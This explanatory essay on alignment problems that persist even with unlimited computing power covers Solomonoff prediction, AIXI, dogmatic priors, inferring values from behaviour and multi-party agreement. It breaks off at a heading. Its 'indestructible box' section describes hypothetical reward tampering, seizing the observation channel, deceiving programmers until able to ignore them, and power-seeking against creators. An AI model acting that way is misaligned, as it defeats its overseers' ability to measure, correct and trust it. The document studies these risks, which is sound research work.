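# Alignment problems that remain unsolved even with unlimited computing power

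## The unlimited computer and the problems it solves

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence pursue the goals its makers intend. Some of its difficulties come from limited computing power. Searching through plans takes time, predicting their results takes more, and faster hardware would speed up both. Faster hardware does not seem to help with other difficulties, such as writing down what people want. One way to sort the field's problems is to imagine that computing power is free and unlimited, and ask which ones remain.

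The idea comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that in 2015 had three researchers and more open problems than they could handle. In a fundraising post that summer, *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares explained that the institute chose problems by asking what it could not solve even if the challenge were far simpler, for example with lots of computing power and a very simple goal. This question divides open AI problems into two classes. In the first, people know a program that would work on a big enough computer but lack a practical version. In the second, nobody could write the program for a computer of any size. Soares put most AI research, including deep learning, in the first class and MIRI's work in the second. His example of the second was programming a Jupiter-sized computer to fill the universe with diamond. He called the division imperfect and heuristic,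 and conceded that the question was a controversial way to find useful research.

MIRI had already published a list of such problems in its technical agenda. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) covers six topics. Four concern an agent that reliably pursues any goal at all: how it should model a world that contains it, compare the actions open to it, reason about logical facts it has not worked out, and judge successors smarter than itself. The fifth is how to build an agent that accepts correction, and the sixth is how machines could learn what to value. The topic of logical facts fits the list less well, since a big enough computer could work most of them out. It stays on the list because an agent cannot simulate ahead of time the whole of a world that contains it.

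Both documents explain the two classes with chess. In April 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay in the Southern Literary Messenger on the Mechanical Turk, a touring chess automaton, and argued (rightly) that there was a man inside. Part of his case was that no mere machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can do algebra, as in Charles Babbage's calculating engine, because each step follows inevitably from the data, but that in chess no move follows necessarily from the last, and the opponent's choices disrupt any sequence the gears have begun. He added that a pure machine "would always win", since a principle good enough to win one game would extend to all of them, and the Turk sometimes lost. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) called this last argument a non sequitur, and also described a procedure that answers the first. A machine could list every legal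 move, then every reply, and so on to the end of each line of play, which must come because the fifty-move rule makes a game a draw after long enough without captures or pawn moves. It could then work backwards from the final positions, marking each earlier one as won, drawn or lost. The whole tree therefore determines a best move even though the position alone does not. Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 lines from the opening, and that at one line per microsecond the first move would take over 10^90 years (the division in fact gives about 10^106). Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion in 1997, did not search the full tree either, but its designers knew they were approximating that search, a method Poe did not have.

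### What the question grants

"Unlimited computing power" here means a finite computer as large and as fast as any given program needs. Such a computer could finish Shannon's chess search. The term excludes hypercomputers, which are imagined machines that also answer questions no ordinary computer can, such as whether any given program will ever halt. This distinction doesn't matter for chess, but it matters for the theory of learning agents below, because no finite computer can run the theory's exact form, though a large and fast enough one could run cut-down versions.

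Chess also provides three things that a program may lack elsewhere. The rules are complete, so Shannon's machine has nothing to find out about the world. They define winning, so nobody has to state a goal. And no sequence of moves on the board can alter the machine. Unlimited computing power cannot reveal the contents of a sealed letter without evidence, supply a goal, or separate a program from the world in which it runs. When somebody claims that brute force solves a problem, it is worth checking whether the problem's setting has provided the information, the goal, or the separation.

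### Prediction

The simplest task that brute force solves is learning to predict. Ray Solomonoff posed this problem in 1964. A machine sees one bit at a time from an unknown source and must predict the next bit. The source can be anything a computer program could simulate.

His method treats every program for a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, as a hypothesis about the source. A program n bits long gets a starting weight of 1/2ⁿ, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program gets half of that. These starting weights, called the universal prior, add up to at most one, provided no program is the beginning of another. As bits arrive, the predictor discards each program whose output disagrees with them and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the remaining programs' outputs.

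The reason this works is simple when the source involves no chance. Suppose the shortest program that prints the true sequence is K bits long. Each time the weighted vote picks the wrong bit, at least half of the remaining weight was on programs that predicted that bit, and the predictor discards them. The total weight starts at one or less and never falls below the weight of that shortest program, 2^−K, so the vote can be wrong at most K times. Leike and Hutter (2015) give the same figure in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

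For a source that involves chance, the hypotheses are programs that output probabilities, and the natural measure of error is the gap between the predicted probability and the true one. Write μ_t for the true probability that bit t is a 1, given everything before it, and M_t for the predictor's. Solomonoff's bound is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\right]\;\le\;\frac{K\ln 2}{2}$$

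where K is now the length in bits of the shortest description of the source. The proof is short. The mixture of all hypotheses contains the true one with weight 2^−K, so the probability it gives to any run of data is at least 2^−K times the true probability. The logarithm of the ratio between the two is therefore never more than K ln 2, however long the run. On average that logarithm is a sum of one term per bit (the relative entropy between the true and the predicted probabilities), and each term is at least twice the squared gap. Divide by two and the bound follows.

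For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the right-hand side is about 347. This bounds the total over an endless sequence, so the errors must shrink toward zero. The expected number of predictions more than 0.1 away from the truth is at most about 34,700, and once those have occurred, every later prediction is within 0.1. The choice of universal machine has little effect on the bound. If one machine can imitate another with a 200-bit translator, using the first in place of the second adds at most 200 bits to K and about 69 to the bound.

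Nobody can run the exact method, because some programs never print another bit and no general test can distinguish them from slow ones. A finite computer can instead consider every program up to some length and run each for up to some number of steps. The same proof holds for any source whose program stays within both limits, with K as the length of the shortest such program. In this sense, prediction belongs in the first of Soares's classes, with a guarantee that few practical learning methods can match.

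### From prediction to action

Marcus Hutter extended the method in 2000 from a machine that watches to one that acts. At each step the agent sends out an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a number *r*, the reward. If the agent knew the true probabilities of the environment, choosing well would be a matter of working through a tree, as in chess. It does not know them, and Hutter's move, as he describes it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, was to put the universal mixture in their place. He called the result AIXI. For an agent that lives until step *m*, its action at step *t* is

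$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over all programs *q* that print exactly the full list of percepts when the universal machine U runs them on the full list of actions. Each program contributes its weight from the universal prior, which depends on its length ℓ(q). Since the list includes the percepts the agent has already received, programs that fail to reproduce them contribute nothing, which is the only way the agent learns. The bracket is the total reward from now to the end. Each sum over a percept adds up the rewards of the possible futures according to their weight, and each "max" picks the best action given everything that would have happened by that point. This is the same tree as Shannon's, except that it averages over what the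 world might do instead of assuming the opponent's best reply.

A small case shows the parts at work. An agent has two steps left and two buttons, and only two programs have survived its experience so far. Under program A, 10 bits long, the left button pays 0.4 and the right button pays nothing. Under program B, 11 bits long, the left button also pays 0.4 and the right button pays 1. The one-bit difference in length makes A twice as probable as B, or 2/3 against 1/3. With a single step left the agent should press left, for a sure 0.4 against an average of 0.33. With two steps the tree looks like this:

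| First button | Reward seen | Probability | Programs left | Best second button | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.4 | 1 | A and B | Left | 0.8 |
| Right | 1 | 1/3 | B | Right | 2 |
| Right | 0 | 2/3 | A | Left | 0.4 |

Pressing left first is worth 0.8. Pressing right first is worth 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0.4, or about 0.93, so AIXI presses right. It accepts a lower expected reward on the first step because what it learns is useful on the second. This curiosity results from the order of the sums and maxima in AIXI's formula and didn't have to be programmed separately. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this as implicitly solving the trade-off between exploring and exploiting.

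AIXI is not computable. Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can still get arbitrarily close to its score when later rewards count for less and less, because an agent could store AIXI's actions for a finite number of early steps in a table and do anything afterwards. The proof shows that such a table exists but doesn't give a way to fill it in. With caps on program length and running time, and a last step *m*, the formula becomes a finite calculation that a computer could finish if it were larger than physically possible.

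### Data, and the choice of machine

A predictor with unlimited computing power still needs evidence, and the bound of 347 measures how much. If a screen displays a password made of 1,000 coin tosses one bit at a time, no predictor on any computer can do better on average than assigning each bit a probability of one half, which gives a squared error of 1/4 per bit and 250 in total. A string like that needs a program of roughly 1,000 bits, so Solomonoff's bound is about 1.4 times the unavoidable error.

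An agent that acts has a harder problem than one that only predicts. The predictor sees every bit whatever it guesses, while the agent sees only the results of its own actions. Suppose one door leads to a reward of 1 forever, another leads to 0 forever, and the agent cannot go back through either. If it chooses wrongly, it will find out but be unable to correct the mistake. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* therefore says that bounds like those for prediction cannot hold for any active agent, and it settles for weaker standards. As in the prediction case, AIXI does come to predict correctly the rewards of the course of action it follows, but it may stay wrong about courses it never tries.

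This makes the choice of universal machine matter much more. In the button example, suppose program B is 12 bits long. Its probability falls to 1/5 and pressing right first is now worth 0.72, so the agent presses left twice and never finds out what the right button does. One extra bit, which could easily come from a different choice of programming language, has changed the agent's behaviour. A third step would make the experiment worthwhile again, so one might hope that a long enough life solves the problem.

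Leike and Hutter show that a universal prior can make an agent keep following a bad policy. They start with any computable policy, such as "always press left", and construct an environment that behaves like the ordinary universal mixture until the agent departs from the policy, then gives zero reward forever. They then build a new prior that gives this environment a weight of one half and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, for some small ε. This prior is still universal, since every computable environment keeps some weight. While the agent follows the policy, both components predict the same percepts, so no experience can shift the odds between them. With ε at 0.01, the agent assigns about 99% probability to getting zero reward forever if it departs, so it expects departing to be worth at most about 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 1. It will therefore follow the policy as long as it expects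 more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. With such a prior, an agent whose policy guesses only one in three bits of a sequence correctly would keep following it, even though a coin flip would be right half the time.

They conclude from it that AIXI is "a relative theory". An AIXI with a bad enough machine scores close to the minimum on Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments. Every policy meets another standard, Pareto optimality, which requires only that no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere.

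It is unclear how much this should worry anyone who wants to call reinforcement learning, the task of maximising reward in an unknown environment, solved in principle. The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say they should count as unnatural, but nobody has a definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried weighting universal machines by how short a program they need to simulate one another, but the distribution this required does not exist. Requiring a short translator to and from a reference machine still leaves the reference machine to be chosen, and the bad machine above needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the good one when ε is 0.01.

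A partial remedy is to make the agent explore more than it calculates is best. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random and acts for a while as if it were true. Another scheme, Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, approaches the best achievable reward on average, whichever universal machine is used. But it does so by taking actions that the agent believes are probably very harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the same standard by falling into a trap, where little reward is available and the best policy is easy to find. More computing power would not help with either problem.

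*From AGI to ASI* states that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior. That still holds, but it is close to true by definition. Soares's post for MIRI claimed that, "roughly speaking", we can brute-force any reinforcement learning problem, and the qualification matters. The claim is sound for prediction. It is also sound for acting in some worlds where mistakes are recoverable. Leike and Hutter exempt a class of environments in which the agent can always get back to where it was, provided that it looks further and further ahead. In other environments, the claim depends on a prior that somebody has to choose, however much computing power is available.

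### The indestructible box

All of this assumed that the reward measured how well the system did the task. Soares illustrated the assumption with an imaginary, indestructible box that shows a picture and some questions about it, waits for answers, scores them for accuracy, and repeats. A capped version of AIXI connected to that box would become extremely good at vision. If the box used conversations instead of pictures, the system would become extremely good at language. Given the box, neither result requires any insight into vision or language.

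The word "indestructible" is needed because AIXI treats each hypothesis as a sealed program. It feeds in a list of actions, reads off the predicted score, and never examines what inside the program produced that score (which might include simulated agents with aims of their own, a separate source of trouble). So it can't distinguish a high score earned by good answers from one produced by tampering with the box. According to MIRI's post, if the box can be opened, the highest-scoring plan is very likely to open it and set it to report the maximum from then on.

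Suppose honest answers earn 0.9 per step, while tampering by opening the box earns zero on the first step and 1 on every step afterwards. Over ten steps, both plans earn 9. From the eleventh step on, tampering has the higher total, and its lead grows with the length of the agent's life. A more intelligent agent would still tamper, because tampering makes the sum in the formula's bracket larger.

Soares and Fallenstein had made the same complaint about Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. They argued that because the measure scores agents on what they observe, the top scorers are likely to be those that seize control of their observation channel, rather than those that bring about what the reward was supposed to indicate. Punishing attempts to tamper does not obviously help, because the punishment arrives through the same channel. In their view, punishment also gives the agent a reason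 to deceive its programmers until it is strong enough to ignore them.

This argument is not a theorem, and the results on bad priors make it less certain. An agent that has never touched the box has no direct evidence of what would happen if it did. The hypotheses "the score depends on my answers" and "the score depends on the state of the box" predict the same scores until somebody tampers with the box, so the agent's prior determines which one it favors. An agent with a sufficiently cautious prior would never touch the box. But it would be odd to rely on such a prior, because the recipe's appeal is that it discovers how its environment works, and a box made of ordinary parts in an ordinary room is simple to discover.

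The wall around the box is also different from the wall around the agent. In Hutter's setting, the agent's computation takes place outside the environment, and only actions and percepts pass between the two. This wall stops the world from altering the agent's program, but it doesn't stop the agent's actions from affecting the box, which is part of the environment. A real computer has neither wall unless someone builds it.

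### Replacing the score

If reward is the weak point, the agent could maximise something else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) work out the mathematics of this approach in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They accept that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it, and suggest that alignment may require a utility function that users can specify. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the agent tries to make that number as high as it can. Their version of AIXI maximises the expected value of a function *u* of its whole history of actions and percepts, instead of the sum of rewards.

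This requires the function to be continuous, which means that a long enough opening stretch of a history determines its value to any desired accuracy. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent may press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* yields a value of 1 − 1/t. The agent should press at some point, but waiting one more step is always better, so there is no best policy for even an unlimited computer to find.

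The generalisation also exposes an implicit choice in the old formula about how to interpret programs that stop producing percepts. The mixture contains such programs, and no algorithm can filter them all out. The usual interpretation is that the agent dies when the percepts stop and receives no further reward. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the stop can equally be interpreted as ignorance about what comes next, and they explore a rule under which the agent assumes the worst continuation the setting allows.

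The two readings can recommend different actions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but brings a one-in-two chance of silence, meaning that the percepts stop. Rewards at step *t* are weighted by 2^−t. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if silence is read as death. If silence is read as ignorance, the same policy is worth 4/3, because the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, the smallest reward in this setting. So the agent that reads silence as ignorance takes the risk, although it is supposedly pessimistic, and the agent that reads silence as death does not. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that silence in the mixture tends to coincide with a chance of death, and they grant that their own reading does not by itself justify the pessimism.

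Wyeth and Hutter's result partly repairs the box. It removes the single number that an outside party controls, which was the most obvious thing to tamper with. But *u* is still a function of what passes through the agent's channels. If *u* counts healthy people in a camera feed, a good enough film in front of the lens will produce a high count, and the optimal policy may well include making the film. Wyeth and Hutter also take *u* as given, so their agent would maximise whichever function its programmers gave it, and a bigger computer would only make it do so more thoroughly.

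## Stating what people value

Somebody has to produce the utility function that Wyeth and Hutter's agent maximises, and the most direct way is to write it by hand. The programmers list the things that make an outcome good, assign a number to each, and have the computer find the plan with the highest total.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that no short list of values would work. *Complexity of value* (Yudkowsky, 2016) claims that a machine that had to act well without learning anything more from people would need a utility function with high Kolmogorov complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints something, and it is the K in Solomonoff's bound. The claim applies to goals that programmers write directly, but not to goals that refer indirectly to human judgement, such as whatever people would conclude after ideal reflection.

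The main evidence is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Dropping an item because it seems to matter only as a means to another could leave it unprotected. Freedom makes people happier, for example, so a weak machine that maximised happiness might protect freedom, because a little more freedom is an easy way to make someone a little happier. A powerful machine would have better ways to increase happiness, and Yudkowsky expects it to produce a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

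Prediction has a simple core. Solomonoff's method takes a few lines to state and works on any computable source. Evolution selected humans for finding fruit and avoiding snakes, and they later used the same abilities to develop general relativity. Yudkowsky claims that values have no such core, so a machine that handles three moral problems well may still fail on a fourth that doesn't resemble them.

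Part of the argument that human values can't be reduced to a simple principle rests on counting. There are 2^8000 strings of 1,000 bytes and fewer than 2^7921 programs of 990 bytes or less, so fewer than one string in 2^79 can be shortened by even 10 bytes. If the exact description of human values takes 1,000 bytes, it would be surprising if a clever principle reduced it to 10. But the count applies to strings picked at random, whereas human values were produced by evolution and culture, and a short program can describe a long process like that.

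*Complexity of value* concedes in a caveat that a fairly simple program might find human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembled humanity. Yudkowsky rules this out because it would take an unrealistic amount of computing and would mistreat the minds it created. Unlimited computing power removes the first objection, so the length of a description of human values is not, on its own, a difficulty that remains under Soares's test. But the program would need some data about humanity to recognise the right species, and after finding it would still have to infer what its members wanted from what they did.

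### Complete knowledge of behaviour

*The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, assumes that a machine has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The table includes the person's answers to every question anyone could ask. The remaining task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this problem "wide open" and thought it would be very tough even if the person were making simple decisions in a toy universe.

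The table does make imitation easy. Suppose a doctor keeps prescribing a drug that works less well than another. A machine with the table can predict every prescription, including the bad ones. To do better than the doctor, it has to treat the bad prescriptions as mistakes and curing patients as the aim, but nothing in the table labels them that way. Ordinary machine learning chooses between models by their accuracy, which doesn't help here because a perfectly accurate model only leads to perfect imitation. The part that lets the machine do better is the model of the person's errors, which in Christiano's words "isn't an afterthought".

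Existing models of human error tend to be simple. Some, for example, assume that people choose at random with a bias toward better options. Christiano objects that human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If we ask what the brain is optimising, the most principled answer is probably something like reproductive success, which few people would want a machine to pursue on their behalf. He also thought that progress in cognitive science might show that the question has no well-defined answer.

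He allowed that the problem is solvable in narrow domains. A driver going from one place to another behaves roughly rationally, and a simple model of the driver's errors is about right. He doubted that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company.

### Planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized this difficulty as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, which is a choice of action for every situation. All of the person's rationality, bias and forgetfulness belongs to the planner. An observer who knows the complete policy wants to recover the reward function. A planner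 and reward function are compatible with the policy if the planner returns that policy when given that reward function.

Suppose that a woman always eats the cake in front of her. She has two actions, eating and refusing, and all four of these pairs are compatible with what she does:

| Planner | Reward for eating | Reward for refusing | How the planner chooses | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | Eats |
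| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward | Eats |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Eats, whatever the rewards | Eats |
| Impulsive | 0.4 | 0.6 | Adds 0.5 for anything within reach, then takes the higher | Eats |

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof uses the rational, anti-rational and indifferent planners. The impulsive planner is closer to what a friend of the woman might suggest. Someone who wanted to help her would buy more cake if they believed the rational account, but would keep it out of the house if they believed the impulsive one.

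More observation would not settle the matter. If she never walks to the kitchen for cake, that fits the impulsive account, but it also fits a rational planner whose reward is 1 for cake on the table and 0 for cake in the kitchen. Any behaviour can be explained as rational in the same way, by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The general theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that produces the policy from the reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and return the policy.

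A machine that acted for the person without knowing her reward would also have no safe choice. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues: for any policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible. With two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 2. Committing to either action risks that full loss, while tossing a coin to choose risks an average loss of 1.

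### Why the simplest account is not the right one

The repaired reward function seems contrived because it amounts to a list of everything the person does. Countless strange theories also fit any set of scientific observations, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. The universal prior makes this preference precise by halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of length. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simplicity does not solve the problem for reward functions.

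A short program can compute the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. A few instructions are also enough to turn the policy into the rational, anti-rational or indifferent pair. Suppose the policy takes a million bits to describe and the extra instructions take 200 in either case. Every compatible pair then needs at least 999,800 bits, and these three pairs need at most 1,000,200.

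A pair that people would accept as a fair account of someone probably takes more bits to describe, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If such details took 10,000 bits beyond those needed to describe the policy, the fair account would be at least 2^9,800 times less probable than each strange one under the universal prior.

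They offer this last step as a conjecture, supported by evidence that judgements about rationality vary between cultures, between people, and within one person when the order of the questions changes. They also point out that thousands of years of work on human rationality have not produced a simple rule for inferring what people want from their behaviour. But if people did consist of a compact reward and a compact planner, that pair might be the shortest description of their behaviour, and an advantage of even 200 bits is enormous under the universal prior.

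The reversed pair is harder to exclude. For any account of a person, there is another that negates every reward and has a planner that seeks low rewards, and the two are almost the same length. Which is slightly shorter may depend on whether the programming language has a shorter command for finding a maximum or a minimum, which has nothing to do with the person. A simplicity rule could therefore find the right structure and still leave open whether the person wanted the things in it or wanted to avoid them.

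This problem does not come from a shortage of computing or data. Armstrong and Mindermann compare it to David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. They conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about rewards or planners that observation cannot supply. They say this is no reason for despair, because people judge one another's wants and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions. A small set of these assumptions might suffice, given enough data.

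### What ideal data reveal once the error model is known

Even if a machine is given the assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is missing, and knows exactly how people make mistakes, the reward may still be ambiguous. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how ambiguous it is with infinite data. They assumed a finite world with known rules, where the reward depends on the current state, the action, and the next state.

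One of their error models is Boltzmann noise, under which a person picks the better option more reliably when the gap in value is larger. For example, if someone prefers one course of action to another 73% of the time, the gap between them is 1 unit, and at 88% it is 2 units. The results for four kinds of data are as follows:

| Infinite data of this kind | What stays unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
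| The full set of best actions in every state | Everything that doesn't change which actions are best |
| Choices with Boltzmann noise in every state | Bonuses that cancel out over time, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of behaviour | At least the scale, and in some worlds everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |
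| Comparisons of stretches with Boltzmann noise | Only the rewards for events that cannot happen |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. A person who never errs picks the better option every time, whether it is better by a little or a lot. Her choices therefore show only how she ranks the options, and a ranking is not enough to choose well when outcomes are uncertain. If three outcomes are worth 0, 0.4 and 1, an even gamble between the worst and the best is worth 0.5, so it beats the middle one. If the middle one is worth 0.6 instead, it beats the gamble, although the ranking hasn't changed.

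Much of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, giving an agent a bonus for entering a room and taking it away when the agent leaves does not change which plan is best. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data, though not error-free comparisons, identify the reward well enough to compute a best policy, provided that the agent acts in the same world in which it learned.

A reward learned from demonstrations can give the wrong values when the environment changes. Suppose a delivery robot has a shortcut that ends in the north yard half the time and in the south yard half the time, and arriving at either is worth 1. A learned reward of 11 for north and −9 for south has the same average, so no demonstration with Boltzmann noise can rule it out. If a new fence makes the shortcut lead south 60% of the time, its true value is still 1, but its value under the learned reward falls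 to −1. Skalse and colleagues prove that this error can be of any size, for every action whose results have changed. More computing power would not correct it, because the demonstrations would still fit both rewards.

The theorem holds only if the reward can vary with the state that follows an action, and it doesn't cover noisy comparisons of stretches, which would distinguish 11 from −9 directly. Skalse and colleagues also suggest learning from several worlds with different rules, since each one excludes rewards that the others allow. But their most favourable result requires people to err exactly as the formula describes, and they acknowledge that people rarely do.

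### Assumptions about error, and other kinds of data

Researchers have tried more realistic error models. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a system that infers a person's goal even when the person fails to reach it. It assumes that people plan a little way ahead, act, and then plan again, so a failed attempt is evidence about the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann review other work that infers people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sightedness. These methods answer the theorem, which shows only that some such assumption is necessary. But a wrong assumption can go unnoticed. If the woman with the cake is impulsive and the machine assumes that she is rational with a little noise, each further slice makes it more confident that she wants cake.

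Another response is to use evidence other than behaviour. Asking people what they want adds nothing to Christiano's table, which already contains all their answers, and somebody still has to decide when to believe them. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values shift with the order of the questions. Brain scans could add information that the table lacks, because two planners can return the same policy through different mechanisms. A scan might show that a person does compare options, which would count against the indifferent planner. But it would not show which signal in the brain represents what she wants and which represents what tempts her. Deciding that takes a further assumption, though perhaps a more modest one.

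People also leave a large written record of how they judge each other's mistakes, and language models trained on it may have absorbed many of their shared assumptions. Treating those judgements as evidence of what people want is itself a fairly natural normative assumption. It comes from human writing and a decision to trust that writing, neither of which computing power supplies.

### The cost of agreeing on many values

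All of these results concern one person with one reward function. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) considers many parties and many objectives, and asks how much the parties must communicate before they agree. The N parties may be people or machines, and each of the M objectives, such as honesty or privacy, gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The parties start with different beliefs about the state, exchange messages, and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. They have agreed when, with high probability, the expected scores of every two parties differ by at most ε on every objective.

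The assumptions are generous in that everyone is rational, has unlimited computing power, and receives every message intact, and nobody works against the rest. The aim is to show that whatever is difficult under these assumptions will be at least as difficult in practice. The bounds below leave out constant factors. In them, ν measures how far apart the parties' beliefs are at the start, and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

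| What the bound covers | Communication |
|---|---|
| Any method of communicating | At least MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| Methods that leave the parties' beliefs no further apart than they began | At least MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Methods that first build a shared starting belief, with each bit shifting the odds by a limited factor | At least MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| An explicit method that fails with probability at most δ | At most MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

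All four hold for parties with unlimited computing power. For parties with limited computing power that learn about the world by sampling it, Nayebi finds that the resources required can grow exponentially when rare events matter. That part of the difficulty belongs to Soares's first class. At least part of the "alignment trilemma" in *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) also belongs there. The trilemma concerns training language models on human feedback, and its constraints include growth in the computation required.

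Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable", but the general bound supports this less strongly than that wording suggests. For one person, one machine, a million objectives and an ε of 0.01, the formula gives about 27 million bits, or 3.3 megabytes, with the constant set to 1. At ten bits a second, the person would need a month to communicate this. The amount of communication becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is astronomical, as in Nayebi's worst case, which has a separate objective for each state of the world. The bounds also show only that some sets of objectives and beliefs require this much communication. Human values may overlap enough to require far less.

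The number of states is a more serious problem. A world that takes 100 yes-or-no facts to describe has about 10^30 states, and the bound for methods that build a shared starting belief grows in proportion to that number. The general formula grows with the square of the number of parties. For five objectives and everyone alive, it gives about 2 × 10^21 bits, or some 270 billion per person. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a plain summary of the work, Nayebi plays down this quadratic growth because AI systems need to agree with people and not with one another, a point that helps when most of the parties are machines.

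The framework also bypasses Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming that objectives already have definite scores. Its test compares the parties' estimates only with each other, so a machine and a person would pass if they shared the same mistaken view of what was good for the person.

Nayebi's own remedy is to specify fewer objectives. A coding agent's objectives have to cover writing working, well-documented code, but not ethics more broadly. For more general systems, he proposes a short list of objectives that nearly everyone could agree on, centred on letting people correct the machine and switch it off.

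### Whether approximate values are enough

This suggests a broader reply, that a machine needs only a rough version of what people want. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, summarises an essay in which Alex Turner takes a similar line. Turner objects to the plan of capturing what people want very precisely in a training objective and then making the machine pursue only that objective. He argues that each step involves an unnecessary difficulty or assumption.

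Yudkowsky argues that values are fragile. A machine given 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description of a good life might achieve none of the value, rather than 95% of it. His example is a description that omits only the requirement that someone conscious experience the life. This is a thought experiment, and its result depends on which 50 bytes are missing. Without the bytes for adventure, the world might be duller but still pleasant. Judging whether a 95% complete description is good enough therefore requires knowing which omissions are serious, which is itself a question about values.

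The loss from a near miss also depends on the scale used to measure it. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* asks whether a future that achieves most of the possible value is an easy or a narrow target, on a scale from extinction at 0% to the best future at 100%. If the target is narrow, a future that looks wonderful to us might score below 60%. A gamble with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction would then be better than getting that future for certain. The essay grants that this isn't intuitively obvious, but rejects the view that the target is easy. Someone who finds the gamble absurd has a reason to reject the scale and to think that approximately correct values would work quite well.

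Christiano's problem already requires only a reasonable approximation, not precision. But the machine in that problem has no way to tell a reasonable approximation from an unreasonable one, such as the anti-rational account of the woman with the cake, which is not close to the truth by any measure. Restricting the machine to modest tasks reduces how much it has to know. One participant in the discussion under *Complexity of value* argued that how much this helps depends on whether there are simple and robust ways to tell good outcomes from catastrophic ones when people make simple-seeming requests. If there are, a machine that only carries out such requests would avoid the problem of identifying values. But if it is still hard to get the machine to paint all the cars pink without tiling the galaxies with pink cars, many of the same questions remain.

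## Letting the computer simulate human judgement

The approaches so far need somebody to extract a person's values and put them into a formula. With unlimited computing power, programmers could instead write a program that outputs the goal, without knowing beforehand what the goal will be. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). The definition fixes n exactly, and a big enough computer could calculate it, although nobody can now. If "what people would want after thinking it over" had an equally exact definition, a big enough computer could work out human values by brute force.

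The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. The wiki entry *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to, for example, what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano gives a version for one person, in which the utility of a world is how good he would judge it to be after "an idealized process of reflection". A computer cannot run this verbal definition, so *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) replaces it with a precise mathematical one.

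### The 2012 proposal

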